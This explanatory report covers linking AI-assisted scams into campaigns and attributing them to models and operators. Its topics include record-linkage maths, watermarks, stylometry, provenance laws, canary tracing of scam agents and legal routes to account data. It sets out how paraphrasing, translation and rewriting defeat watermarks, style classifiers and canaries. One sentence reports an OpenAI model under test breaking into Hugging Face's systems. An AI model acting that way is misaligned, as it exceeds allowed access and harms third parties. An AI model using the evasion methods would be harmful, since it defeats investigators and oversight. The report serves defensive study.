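Text matching is more useful when combined with a graph. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research on scam texts, describes SmishViz, a tool that groups similar messages and then connects the groups through the websites they lead to. It can therefore link several templates to one campaign when text matching alone would have separated them. The review also reports a 2021 study in which one campaign sent more than half of the fortune-telling scam texts, and one campaign likewise dominated insurance scams. When one campaign dominates a type of scam, two similar messages of that type have a fair chance of coming from the same sender.

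### How much a match is worth

A shared wallet is better evidence than a shared hosting company that two scams belong to one campaign. Statisticians developed a way to measure such differences in strength of evidence while trying to decide which entries in two sets of official records refer to the same person. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) covers the history. In 1959, Howard Newcombe and colleagues linked 34,138 Canadian birth records to 114,471 marriage records using surnames, initials and birthplaces, none of which was reliable alone. They found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of their links were wrong. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned the approach into a general theory ten years later.

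The theory needs two numbers for each trait. Applied to scam websites, *m* is how often two sites from the same campaign match on the trait, and *u* is how often two unrelated sites match on it by chance. The weight of a match is log₂(*m*/*u*). Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to some free record-linkage software, shows how to add up the weights:

total weight = log₂(prior odds) + log₂(*m*₁/*u*₁) + log₂(*m*₂/*u*₂) + …

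The prior odds are the odds that a random pair belongs together before anyone looks at its traits. Each point of weight doubles the odds. A total of zero means an even chance, and a total of 7 means about 99%.

Suppose there are 10,000 scam sites, in campaigns of 20 sites each. Any given site is in the same campaign as 19 others and in a different campaign from the remaining 9,980, so the prior odds that two randomly chosen sites belong to the same campaign are about 1 to 525. The table starts from those odds and adds one trait at a time, using invented values for *m* and *u*.

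| What the pair shares | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Weight | Odds of the same campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | – | – | – | – | 1 to 525 |
| Hosting company | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.6 | 1 to 175 |
| Wallet | 0.3 | 0.000001 | 300,000 | 18.2 | About 570 to 1 |

Shared hosting does badly at linking sites, even though most pairs within a campaign share it, because far more unrelated pairs share it too. The 10,000 sites form about 50 million pairs, of which only 95,000 are within the same campaign. Of those, 57,000 share hosting, but so do nearly 10 million unrelated pairs. Only 28,500 of the same-campaign pairs share a wallet, but only about 50 unrelated pairs do.

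In a graph, a single false pair can merge two campaigns, so even 50 false pairs could affect as many as 100 of the 500 campaigns if each pair joined a different two. An investigator might therefore accept a single shared wallet as a link between two sites, but want a second connection before merging two large clusters.

Mismatches also lower the score, but in this example two sites with different wallets lose only about half a point, because 70% of pairs within a campaign have different wallets. So a scammer who uses many wallets deprives investigators of a strong clue but gives them little reason to rule out a link.

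Fellegi and Sunter's method classifies each comparison as a link, a possible link or no link. A person has to review the possible links. Where to put the cut-offs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For example, a bank that only wants to show customers a warning can accept weaker evidence than one that wants to freeze an account.

The rarity of the value two sites share also matters. Two records with the first name "Xander" are more likely to belong to the same person than two with "John". Similarly, sharing a server that hosts a dozen sites is better evidence of a link than sharing Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for a large part of the web. About 45% of the sites in the *Anansi* study were behind Cloudflare.

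Accurate values for *m* and *u* are hard to find. Investigators can estimate *u* from a broad sample of sites they believe are unrelated. To estimate *m*, they need confirmed campaigns, and there are few of these. The confirmed ones may also be unusual, because an operator who reuses a wallet everywhere is easier to catch. The graph studies of scams don't report error rates like Newcombe's, and *Cybersquatting in Web3*, like Ma and colleagues, describes its clusters only as potential campaigns.

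### When several clues are really one

Adding the weights is valid only if the traits are independent, meaning that among unrelated sites, a match on one trait does not make a match on another more likely. *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm* (Resnick, 2017) gives an example of how this fails with people. Two strangers with the same first name are more likely to have the same surname, because both names vary with ethnicity.

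When traits occur together on scam websites, the usual reason is a kit, a ready-made package of pages and code that its maker sells or rents to many customers. Take the same 10,000 sites, and suppose two of them match on page layout, image files and a piece of code. If each match has an *m* of 0.8 and a *u* of 0.01, each multiplies the odds by 80. Adding all three weights gives odds of about 975 to 1 that the sites belong together. But if all three traits come from one kit, any site with the first also has the other two. The three matches should then count as one, which leaves the odds at between 6 and 7 to 1 against the sites belonging together.

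In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found 289 emails that all listed the same four payment addresses, one for each of four cryptocurrencies. The shared addresses are excellent evidence that the emails are connected, but they count as one piece of evidence rather than four because they always appeared together.

Kits are common enough that matching scam sites may have different operators. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* mentions Tycoon 2FA, which criminals rent as a service, and Google's lawsuits over another kit called Lighthouse. The cheap replica trading site that one of Gressel and colleagues' interviewees heard about would have the same effect, because all its buyers would have matching sites.

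In November 2025, Google found COINBAIT, a phishing kit whose pages imitated a major cryptocurrency exchange to steal login details. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) links part of this activity with high confidence to UNC5356, Google's name for a cluster that uses texts and phone calls to phish customers of banks and cryptocurrency companies. Google based the link on shared infrastructure and on domains it had already attributed to UNC5356.

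The COINBAIT kit's code also wrote messages to the browser's log as it ran, including a line for each password that a victim tried. The messages consistently began with the label "Analytics:". Google calls them a unique fingerprint for this family of code, so anyone who finds them on another page can be fairly sure that the page comes from COINBAIT. Together with traces of a website-building tool called Lovable, the messages also suggest that AI wrote much of the code.

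Investigators can't be sure from shared log lines who put a COINBAIT page online. The lines are strong evidence that two pages use the same code, because pages from different kits would almost never share them by chance, so *u* is tiny. They can be much weaker evidence that the pages have the same *operator*, because *u* then depends on how many customers the kit has, which nobody outside the business knows. Google warns that there is some evidence that COINBAIT "may be a service provided to multiple disparate threat actors". It attributes only "a portion" of the activity to UNC5356, based on servers and domains.

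Investigators can link scams through shared fake identities in much the same way. In "False Witness", the scheme behind the fake bar association card, scammers charged fraud victims upfront fees on the promise of recovering their money. They used ChatGPT to write material for at least six fake law firms. OpenAI's investigators found some of the same invented attorneys on several of the firms' websites. The attorneys' portraits apparently came from social media or an image generator.

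A real lawyer may change firms but is unlikely to work at several at once, so the same attorney appearing on several firms' sites is a better clue than a shared page design. It isn't conclusive, because different gangs could buy a kit that includes the lawyers' profiles, or steal the same photograph. OpenAI also had the ChatGPT accounts, so it didn't have to rely on this clue. Someone with only the six websites would have a weaker case that one group ran them all, and could look for a shared wallet or Telegram account to strengthen it.

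### What AI changes

AI probably makes scam wording easy to vary, while payment routes and infrastructure still take money and effort to replace. If so, investigators should rely less on wording and more on payment routes.

Laboratory work confirms that AI-written phishing emails can vary widely in wording. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had five language models write several phishing emails to the same person. On average, two such emails shared only about a fifth of their combined vocabulary, so a filter that looks for copied sentences would find few matches.

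Many real scammers don't reword their messages, though. The 600 identical job offers in *Anansi* date from a time when any chatbot could have rewritten each one in seconds. Where wording does vary, AI may not be the reason. Reply-based scams rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely available, but Lu and Butler could not tell which messages a model had written. People who improvise through a long conversation also vary their wording. Matching messages by meaning can link some that are worded differently, but it also groups together everyone who runs the same type of scam.

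Photographs, like text, could become harder to trace as scammers use AI, but there is little sign of this yet in the task scams. Pitumpe and Rahmati checked 25 Telegram profile pictures with a detector, which flagged three as AI-generated. They traced the others to real people's social media accounts. The sample is small and such detectors make mistakes. Still, unlike a generated face, a stolen photograph has an original that investigators can find. AI's effect on code is harder to predict. COINBAIT was probably built with AI and had a more distinctive fingerprint than many handmade pages, although a new build might not have the same one.

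The prediction about payments does worse than one might expect, although the first evidence supports it. Park and colleagues examined 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026, of which 7,606 asked for cryptocurrency and gave a valid wallet address. 17.2% of the addresses accounted for 75.3% of all appearances, and one address appeared in 465 different emails. The researchers had already removed exact duplicates, so the shared address linked emails that a search for identical text would not have linked. Some of these emails may have differed very little, since two of the subject lines were the same apart from an exclamation mark.

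But the emails that asked for Litecoin, a smaller cryptocurrency, mostly gave a new address each time. They contained 917 different addresses in the newer format, which appeared 1,070 times in total. One of the scammers in *Anansi* gave out a different address at each request and said that each was valid for only 30 minutes. Creating a wallet address is free and instant, so scammers can replace addresses as easily as they can reword an email.

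Wallet matching also leads investigators to the senders whose addresses appear most often, who may not be the ones taking the most money. The most widely reused address in Park and colleagues' data had received only $1,801. Among Bitcoin addresses that received anything, how often an address appeared had almost no relation to how much it received. The five largest Litecoin payments each went to an address that appeared in a single email.

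Websites provide mixed evidence for linking scams. Ma and colleagues found that scammers who pose as officials or police tend to use throwaway domains, whereas those who build a relationship with the victim keep theirs for longer, presumably because the victim has to come back. These longer-lasting domains are useful to investigators because text matching works worst on relationship scams. However, the researchers' definition of a long-lasting domain includes the use of services like Cloudflare, which hide the server behind it, so investigators may be unable to see which other sites share that server even if the domain lasts for months.

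Accounts further along the payment route are harder to replace. Scammers usually need an account at an exchange to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and regulated exchanges ask for identity documents. Pitumpe and Rahmati suggest that the scammers they met used stolen identities, forged papers or recruits with real accounts, all of which take more effort than creating a new wallet. If a hundred disposable addresses send their money to one such account, tracing the transfers links them again. None of these studies measured how long an operator keeps the same exchange account, so it is unclear how long this link lasts.

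## Can investigators tell which AI model a scam used?

A shared wallet can link two scams, but it doesn't show which AI model wrote their messages. Identifying the model takes other evidence, which varies widely in quality. A provider that still has its logs can often determine whether its own model was used. Outsiders sometimes find a hidden mark in a file or a model's name in a scammer's code, but they are unlikely to identify the model reliably from the wording of a few short messages alone.

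| Evidence, strongest first | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Match in the provider's log | This provider's model produced this text or image | Someone may have pasted the text in; the log may have expired |
| Watermark or signed record | A particular company's system produced or edited the file | Editing or a screenshot can remove it, so its absence proves little |
| API address or model name in code | The software can send requests to that model | The address may belong to a relay; the scammer may change the settings |
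| Traces of a building tool | Someone used that tool to make the site or program | The tool may run on another company's model |
| Writing style | Which known model the text most resembles | The true source may be a person, or a model nobody tested |

### Matching a message to a log

If a bank sends a provider the text of a fraudulent letter, the provider can search its stored conversations for the letter or close variants. If its model wrote the same 300 words an hour before the victim received them, the letter almost certainly came from that model.

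The investigator has to check whether the matching text is in the user's prompt or the model's reply. People who receive a suspicious message often paste it into a chatbot to ask whether it is a scam, so the same message may appear in several victims' prompts. Only a match in a reply suggests that the model wrote the text, and even then the user may have supplied it and asked the model to correct the spelling. A short match is also weaker evidence, because a greeting such as "Hi, how was your weekend?" probably appears in the replies to thousands of honest users.

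Failing to find a match is much weaker evidence, because the scammer may have edited the text or the provider may have deleted the conversation. At best, it rules out that provider's own model.

### Watermarks and signed records

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a provider adds to its model's output. In text, the pattern lies in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) showed how to hide a signal in the choice of tokens.

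Their software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The division looks random and changes at every step, so a reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can recreate the lists, count the green tokens and calculate how surprising the count is:

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

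Here *T* is the number of tokens, *G* is the number that are green, and *γ* is the share expected to be green by chance. Suppose the lists are equal in size and a 100-token letter has 70 green tokens. Chance would give about 50, so *z* is (70 − 50)/5, or 4. Unmarked text would have 70 or more green tokens about once in 25,000 times.

A text message of 20 tokens with 14 green ones has the same 70% share, but its *z* is only 1.8. About 6% of unmarked messages would score at least that high by chance, so an investigator who screened 10,000 of them would get nearly 600 false alarms. Many opening messages in scams are even shorter.

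Editing also weakens the signal. If a rewrite brings the 100-token letter down to 60 green tokens, *z* falls to 2, and unmarked text would score at least that high about 3% of the time. Each changed word affects the count twice, because it also determines the list for the next word. Translation replaces all the tokens, so this kind of detector has nothing left to count. If the translating model adds its own watermark, that model's detector will correctly identify the translator but miss the model that wrote the original.

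Since 2024, Google has marked text from its Gemini app with SynthID, which chooses words differently but also relies on a statistical bias that can be detected with a key. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had built a text watermark and was still deciding whether to release it. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that watermarking works only where a provider chooses to embed a mark. Anyone who runs an open-weight model privately can leave the mark out, because they control the software that would add it.

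Under the C2PA standard, which OpenAI, Google, Adobe and others support, the software that makes an image attaches a signed provenance record, which says where the image came from. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the image and the company's cryptographic signature. Anyone can check the signature, and if somebody moves the record to a different image, the fingerprint won't match. An intact record is therefore very good evidence that someone used the company's tool, though possibly only to retouch a real photograph.

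Scam pictures seldom arrive with their attached record intact, because many messaging apps discard such data when they compress a photograph, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. A watermark in the pixels is more likely to survive, so some providers use both.

### What the marking laws require

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect that they are artificial. The marks must be as robust and reliable as is technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to give systems already on the market until 2 December, so the grace period has only just ended.

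The Act requires a mark showing that AI made or altered the content. The mark does not have to name the model, so a provider could comply without helping anyone tell its model from another. The Act also exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. This exemption might well cover correcting the grammar in a scammer's draft. Translation is harder to classify, and scam workers use chatbots for both.

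California's AI Transparency Act is more useful for model attribution, but it doesn't cover text. It applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. In images, video and audio, they must include a hidden disclosure that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer the public a free tool for checking whether their system made a file. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

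A 2025 amendment moved the start of these duties from January to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, it also requires large online platforms, including mass messaging services, to check shared files for provenance data and show users what they find, and bars them from knowingly removing that data. This could help with the fake portraits and documents used in scams, since many of these records disappear on platforms. But most of what a romance scammer sends is text, and a gang with its own copy of an open-weight model is unlikely to comply with either law.

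### Names and addresses left in code

Scam software that uses a model over the internet needs an address to send its requests to. If investigators obtain the program, they may find the address of a provider's API, the name of a model, or the prompt.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found all of these in PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android app. The app sent a description of the victim's screen to Google's API address and requested a model called gemini-2.5-flash-lite. The model's reply specified where the app should tap or swipe. PROMPTSPY takes over phones rather than chatting with victims, but an automated scam chatbot would need the same kinds of settings.

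A model's name in the code is good evidence of which model the program was set up to use when someone copied it. PROMPTSPY's controllers could replace its API keys remotely without reinstalling the app, and a scammer could change models just as easily if the software allowed it. The address a program contacts may also not show which company's model it uses. Google describes relay tools that pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single address, which accepts requests in OpenAI's format whichever company's model handles them. An investigator who saw only the format could name the wrong company.

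The tools used to build a scam website also leave traces. The COINBAIT phishing kit, for example, loaded images from an address belonging to the website builder Lovable. Such a trace identifies the builder, which can then check its records. It may not identify the model, because a builder may use models from several companies and switch between them.

When investigators have no names or addresses, they have to rely on the style of the code. Google's analysts examined a program that criminals planned to use to get around two-factor authentication. It had long explanatory comments, a tidy textbook layout and an invented severity score for the flaw it exploited. The analysts concluded with high confidence from these features that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw. They did not believe the model was Gemini, and they did not name another. Code from many models has these features,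 so they are much better evidence that AI was involved than of which model was used.

### Guessing from writing style

AI models differ in how they write. One may favour certain phrases, and another may add headings to everything. Researchers collect text from several known models, train software to recognise the differences, and test it on text that was not used in training.

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) gave about 800 open-ended prompts to eight models from different families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their classifier used layout, grammar, word choice and meaning to identify the right model 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Word choice was the most useful of these features. With only layout and punctuation habits, the classifier was right 52% of the time, which fell to 26% after the researchers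 removed formatting, capitals and punctuation.

When another model paraphrased the whole text, the classifier's overall accuracy fell to 72%. Paraphrasing followed by the same stripping cut it to 56%. The classifier was then wrong nearly half the time, but its accuracy was still well above chance, so a light rewrite does not completely hide which model was used.

Ko and colleagues used a method that is more robust to change. They adapted a separate copy of a language model to the writing of each of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). The system then checks which copy best predicts the words of a new text. It limits how much any one word can count, so a single odd phrase cannot decide the result. On texts of 90 to 220 words, it identified the correct family 99.7% of the time when the subjects and model versions were the same as in training.

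The results hardly changed when the researchers had the models write about new subjects in a persona, but they changed a lot when the researchers used new model versions.

| Test | Condition | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modarres and colleagues, 8 models | Unaltered answers | 81% | 12.5% |
| | Fully paraphrased | 72% | 12.5% |
| | Paraphrased and stripped of formatting, capitals and punctuation | 56% | 12.5% |
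| Ko and colleagues, 5 families | Familiar subjects and versions | 99.7% | 20% |
| | New subjects and personas | 98% | 20% |
| | Newer model versions | 84% | 20% |
| | Both changes together | 74% | 20% |

The gap between 81% and 99.7% is probably due largely to the amount of training text. Ko and colleagues had roughly 30,000 examples from each family, while the other study had about 800 from each model. The 74% is more useful to an investigator, because providers keep releasing new versions and investigators can't know in advance which subjects a scam will cover. The best earlier method reached 65% in the same test.

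That earlier method came from Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2025), who reported in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* that it could tell five chatbots apart with 97% accuracy. They also found that much of the pattern survived when another model translated the text. So translation, which would remove a word-based watermark, may leave some of a model's style intact. But *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a test collection of long texts in several languages, says that existing attribution methods generalise poorly and that the main multilingual study before it relied on short news articles.

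Scam messages are harder to trace to a model than the texts in these tests. About 95% of the texts in the study by Modarres and colleagues had more than 50 words, and Ko and colleagues used no texts under 90 words, while a scammer's text message may have ten. Modarres and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped sharply on tasks that leave a model little freedom in what to write. Translating a worker's reply is such a task. A real conversation may also mix a model's sentences with other people's, as in "Wrong Number".

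### When the true source is not on the list

In the tests above, the software picks the most likely author from a list of five or eight models, one of which did write the text. *kNNProxy* (2026) also used a fixed list. It separated four older models with 84% accuracy, and most of its errors attributed Claude's writing to Llama 2 or Google's PaLM 2. If a person or an unlisted model wrote the message, this kind of software will still name a model on its list unless its designers let it give no answer.

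Distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher", makes this worse because the student picks up some of the teacher's style. Ko and colleagues ran their system on students whose teachers were publicly known, and it identified the right teacher every time, even when students of the same teacher were built on different base models. This result is helpful to a company that suspects copying, but it also suggests that fraud investigators may mistake a scam message from a student model for the teacher's work if the student is missing from the list.

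Adding the student model to the list helps, but how much varies. Modarres and colleagues could tell one Mistral model from its student more than 99% of the time, but a Llama model from its student only 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their classifier did even worse on two sizes of Llama 3.1, which it told apart only 61% of the time. Style may therefore help identify a model's family even when it is much too weak to identify the version.

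### Pictures and cloned voices

Image generators also leave faint patterns in the pixels that software can learn to recognize. In 2019, Ning Yu, Larry Davis and Mario Fritz trained a classifier to separate real photographs from the output of four generators, and it was right more than 98% of the time. Noise, blurring and compression greatly reduced its accuracy until the researchers trained it on images altered in those ways. Those four generators are now obsolete, but compression is still a problem because a scammer's photograph has usually been through at least one app before an investigator sees it.

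The best-known case of a cloned voice being traced to its software involved politics. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters got calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The security company Pindrop compared a recording with samples from more than 100 speech generators and told Wired that the recording was over 99% likely to have come from ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice cloning. Bloomberg then reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible, and the man who made the recording later told NBC News that he had used the company's software.

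Pindrop was right, even though it worked from telephone audio, which loses much of the detail in a voice. But one success isn't enough to estimate an error rate. Confirmation came from the account and the man himself. A scam victim who remembers a call but did not record it has no audio to analyze.

### How often a flag is right

How far an investigator can trust a particular result depends on both the detector's accuracy and how common the model is among the messages the detector examines.

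In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 scam messages, 2,000 came from model A. In good conditions, a detector catches 90% of the messages from model A and wrongly flags 5% of the others. After the scammers start paraphrasing, it catches 50% and wrongly flags 15%.

| | Good conditions | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 1,800 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 |
| False flags | 400 of 8,000 | 1,200 of 8,000 |
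| All flags | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 45% |

The detector raises the same number of flags in both cases, so an investigator who watched only the total would not notice that most of the flags were now wrong.

A flag multiplies the prior odds, just as shared traits on scam websites do. The prior odds here are 1 to 4. In good conditions, a flag multiplies them by 18 (90% divided by 5%), giving 4.5 to 1. After paraphrasing, it multiplies them by only about 3.3, giving 0.83 to 1.

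Even the good detector would mostly raise false alarms for a little-used model. If only 200 of the 10,000 messages came from model A, the detector would flag 180 of them and 490 others, so only 27% of its flags would be correct. Nobody knows what share of scam messages any given model writes. ChatGPT was so common among the compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed that guessing "ChatGPT" for any AI-written message might have been right more often than a mediocre detector.

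In good conditions, a second flag from the same campaign would raise the odds to 81 to 1 if it were independent of the first. But messages built from one template, like websites built from one kit, may count as only one piece of evidence.

### Services that hide their model, and one that advertised it

Investigators may find an AI product's name in an advertisement or on a seized phone. The name is a useful lead, but sellers choose it for their own reasons, so it may not identify the model the product uses.

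Xanthorox is a toolkit for writing malware and running phishing campaigns, sold on underground forums. Its sellers called it a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI". Such a system would appeal to criminals because no outside company could read their prompts or close their accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, rather than a custom model. The sellers had connected these products through freely available software. Google closed the accounts and projects it had linked to the service.

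The buyers' prompts had therefore passed through at least one company that could keep records of them. An investigator who believed the advertisement would have concluded that no provider had logs to request.

A Telegram bot for romance scammers took the opposite approach. Anthropic (2025) described it in an August report after an independent researcher pointed the company to it. The bot offered several AI models and promoted Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning it was good with emotions. Customers used Claude to write replies to their targets and other models to improve profile pictures. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, wrote to them mainly in Chinese, and supported scams aimed at the United States, Japan and South Korea.

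This seller named the model because customers would pay for it. But the bot's Telegram handle contained the word "ChatGPT", so someone who had only the handle might have contacted OpenAI about messages that Claude wrote. An advertisement also doesn't prove which model a particular customer received, since a seller could promise an expensive model and supply a cheap one. In both cases, the provider is much better placed than the buyer to check the claim.

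### When a well-known chatbot passes requests on

Even the name of a legitimate chatbot may not identify the model that replied. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers its answers.

Anthropic says that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, relayed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. DeepSeek allegedly looked for customers who reached its models through certain coding tools, such as Claude Code, and relayed requests from only some of them. According to Anthropic, both companies also saved Claude's answers to train their own models.

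Anthropic's examples involve surveillance and company software, and it does not say that any scammer's requests were relayed. But relaying could complicate a fraud investigation. Suppose a scam worker asked Kimi for a love letter and Moonshot relayed the request to Claude. The worker's phone would show Kimi, while a good style test would point to Claude. Anthropic's logs would contain the letter, but under an account that Moonshot's proxy network had opened, with no visible connection to the worker. Moonshot might be the only company able to link the letter to the worker.

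Anthropic competes with both accused companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and has an obvious interest in the accusation, but it is also best placed to see what reached its own servers. Neither company admitted or denied the accusation when Bloomberg contacted them. Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026).

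China's commerce ministry has called American officials' claims of large-scale distillation baseless in fact and in law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). That reply concerned how Chinese companies train their models and didn't address whether Kimi's customers were getting Claude's answers. China's internet regulator has since begun investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the possible leak of user data to Anthropic, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The regulator could demand the companies' routing records, which would show which model answered each customer.

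## How does an investigation get from a scam to a named operator?

Once investigators know which provider's model a scam chatbot runs on, they can ask that provider whose account the chatbot uses. They then have to find out who controls the account and convince a court or sanctions authority that this person ran the scam. Most publicly known cases of AI-assisted fraud stop before that point.

### From a conversation to an account

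A victim can see what a scam chatbot writes but not which account pays for the model, while the provider can see the account but usually can't tell where the replies end up. The same split caused trouble in 2026, when an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face spotted and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its test, but the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible.

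*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to connect what the two sides know. The method applies to AI agents, which are programs that use a model to act on their own, for example by chatting with hundreds of victims. It relies on a "canary", a marker that someone plants to see where it turns up later.

A victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority takes over the victim's side of the chat and puts a canary in its messages. The agent has to send those messages to the model to get a reply, so the provider's log records the canary alongside an account. The authority then tells the provider what it planted and when. The provider searches only sessions active around that time and produces a ranked list of matches. The scammer does not have to cooperate or know about the search.

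The simplest canary is an unusual string of characters, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19. In the researchers' tests, a text search recovered every code they had put into a conversation. But a scammer's software could reword each incoming message before the model reads it, which would destroy the code. In that case, the researchers use features of meaning or style, such as the caller's mood or how they frame a topic, which usually survive rewording.

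One such feature can't identify anyone, because many callers are angry. The authority therefore draws a secret combination of *k* features from a longer list, and the provider reports a match when it finds at least *m* of them. The list for conversations had 30 writing patterns. There are 142,506 ways to choose five of them, so a scammer who knows the list still doesn't know which five the authority chose. The researchers also dropped patterns that were very rare in ordinary text, because those would stand out.

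Romance scams suit this method because the scammer wants the victim to write back. If an agent picks its own contacts and ignores everyone else, the authority has to guess where the agent will go next and leave canaries there, for instance on a web page it is likely to read.

### How often the match is right

The researchers tested the method on 200,000 twelve-turn conversations about everyday requests for help, which a small language model had generated. Another model marked a conversation by rewriting one of the user's turns for each chosen pattern. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, then looked for the patterns. The researchers used about 180,000 unmarked conversations to measure how often the probe matched the wrong conversation.

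| Patterns planted | Patterns needed | What the scammer does | Marked conversations found | Unmarked conversations matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Nothing | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 3 | Rephrases everything | 83.1% | – |
| 5 | 3 | Rewrites every pattern on the list | 19.2% | – |
| 9 | 6 | Nothing | 79.0% | 0.2% |

A scammer who knows the list can defeat the five-pattern version. In a separate test with nine patterns, the provider still found 84.7% of the marked conversations after the same kind of rewriting. The rewriting doubled the length of the messages and removed over a quarter of the names and numbers in them. That would cause problems for a romance scammer if the software lost the victim's name or the sum she had just offered to send.

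The scammer could instead abandon any conversation that contains enough patterns from the list. With the settings in the last row of the table, the scammer would also abandon 84% of ordinary conversations, and therefore most of the victims.

The method also found about 96% of marked sessions for an automated hacker and 97% of marked pages for a program that collects web pages, with false match rates of 3.6% and 10.6%, respectively. These results may overstate the method's accuracy because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more data, and the researchers did not run a test that corrected for length.

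Even a low rate of false matches is a problem when many conversations are active. If 100,000 are active in the time window, a rate of 1.5% produces about 1,500 innocent matches alongside the one the police want. The stricter setting still produces 200, and misses the right conversation about one time in five. If the two results were independent, a second round with freshly drawn patterns would leave less than one innocent match on average, but would catch the real conversation only 62% of the time. The results probably aren't fully independent, because a long and expressive conversation is more likely to match any set of patterns.

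A random code produces hardly any of these false matches. The researchers recommend it mainly for agents whose owners mean no harm, since a determined criminal could strip it out, but it may work on more scammers than they assume. Many scam workers paste victims' messages into ChatGPT by hand to translate them, and if a message contains a code that looks like an odd order number, the worker sends that code to OpenAI. The researchers tested only automated agents, so nobody has measured how well this would work on people.

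Searching for a code takes little computing. The search time grows in proportion to the number of sessions in the window, not the size of the whole log, and comparing tokens was about twice as fast as comparing characters. But the speed test stopped at 13,000 documents, a small fraction of a large provider's traffic. Searching for patterns of meaning takes more computing, because the provider has to run a classifier on every active session. It also has to keep the classifier's inputs for a while, and the authority has to make its request before they are deleted. The researchers do not estimate the financial cost of either search to a provider.

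The method fails if the scammer runs an open-weight model privately or if the provider keeps no logs. The matching account may also belong to a reseller, or to a victim who asked a chatbot about the messages.

It could also help a government find people who have done nothing wrong. Officials could send a journalist an email containing a distinctive phrase, wait for the journalist to have a chatbot translate it, and ask the chatbot's provider which account submitted the phrase. Chocron and colleagues would allow requests only from authorised bodies, keep a record of each one, and have the provider review a match before acting on it. The provider would run the search itself, so the authority would not see other people's chats. These safeguards depend heavily on who counts as authorised. The researchers' examples include infrastructure companies as well as police, and companies have no equivalent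 of the judges who oversee police.

### From an account to a person

An account in the name of "James Smith" with a disposable email address doesn't identify the person using it, so police will want the payment and connection records, and often the prompts too. In the United States, they can usually get a subpoena, a formal demand for records, without showing a judge much. To get a search warrant, they must persuade a judge that there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime.

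OpenAI's policy, which took effect in January, lets American agencies get account details with a subpoena but requires a warrant or its equivalent for prompts and replies (OpenAI, 2026). In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the Stored Communications Act, the main US law on data held by online services, requires this anyway. Courts have long treated what people type into websites as communications, and a prompt is hard to distinguish from a search query. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has a vaguer policy that mentions subpoenas, court orders and warrants together. The FBI still obtained a warrant when it wanted a known suspect's Grok prompts.

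These procedures take time, and many of the logs expire after 30 days. Police can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they get the legal papers.

Fraud usually crosses borders, which adds another delay. Police send requests to OpenAI's Irish company if the suspect lives in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and to its American company in most other cases. French detectives with French victims and a suspect in Cambodia would therefore have to send their request to the American company. It sometimes accepts a foreign order directly, if the order would bind a company in the requesting country and complying is consistent with US law. Otherwise the request has to go from one government to another, for example under a mutual legal assistance treaty.

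OpenAI also tells users about a government's demand before it hands over their data, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. Police who don't want to warn a scammer will usually need a court order that bars the company from telling him. They can use a faster route in emergencies, but only if someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. A pensioner about to send her savings to a fake trading site would not qualify, but a worker being beaten by guards at a scam compound might.

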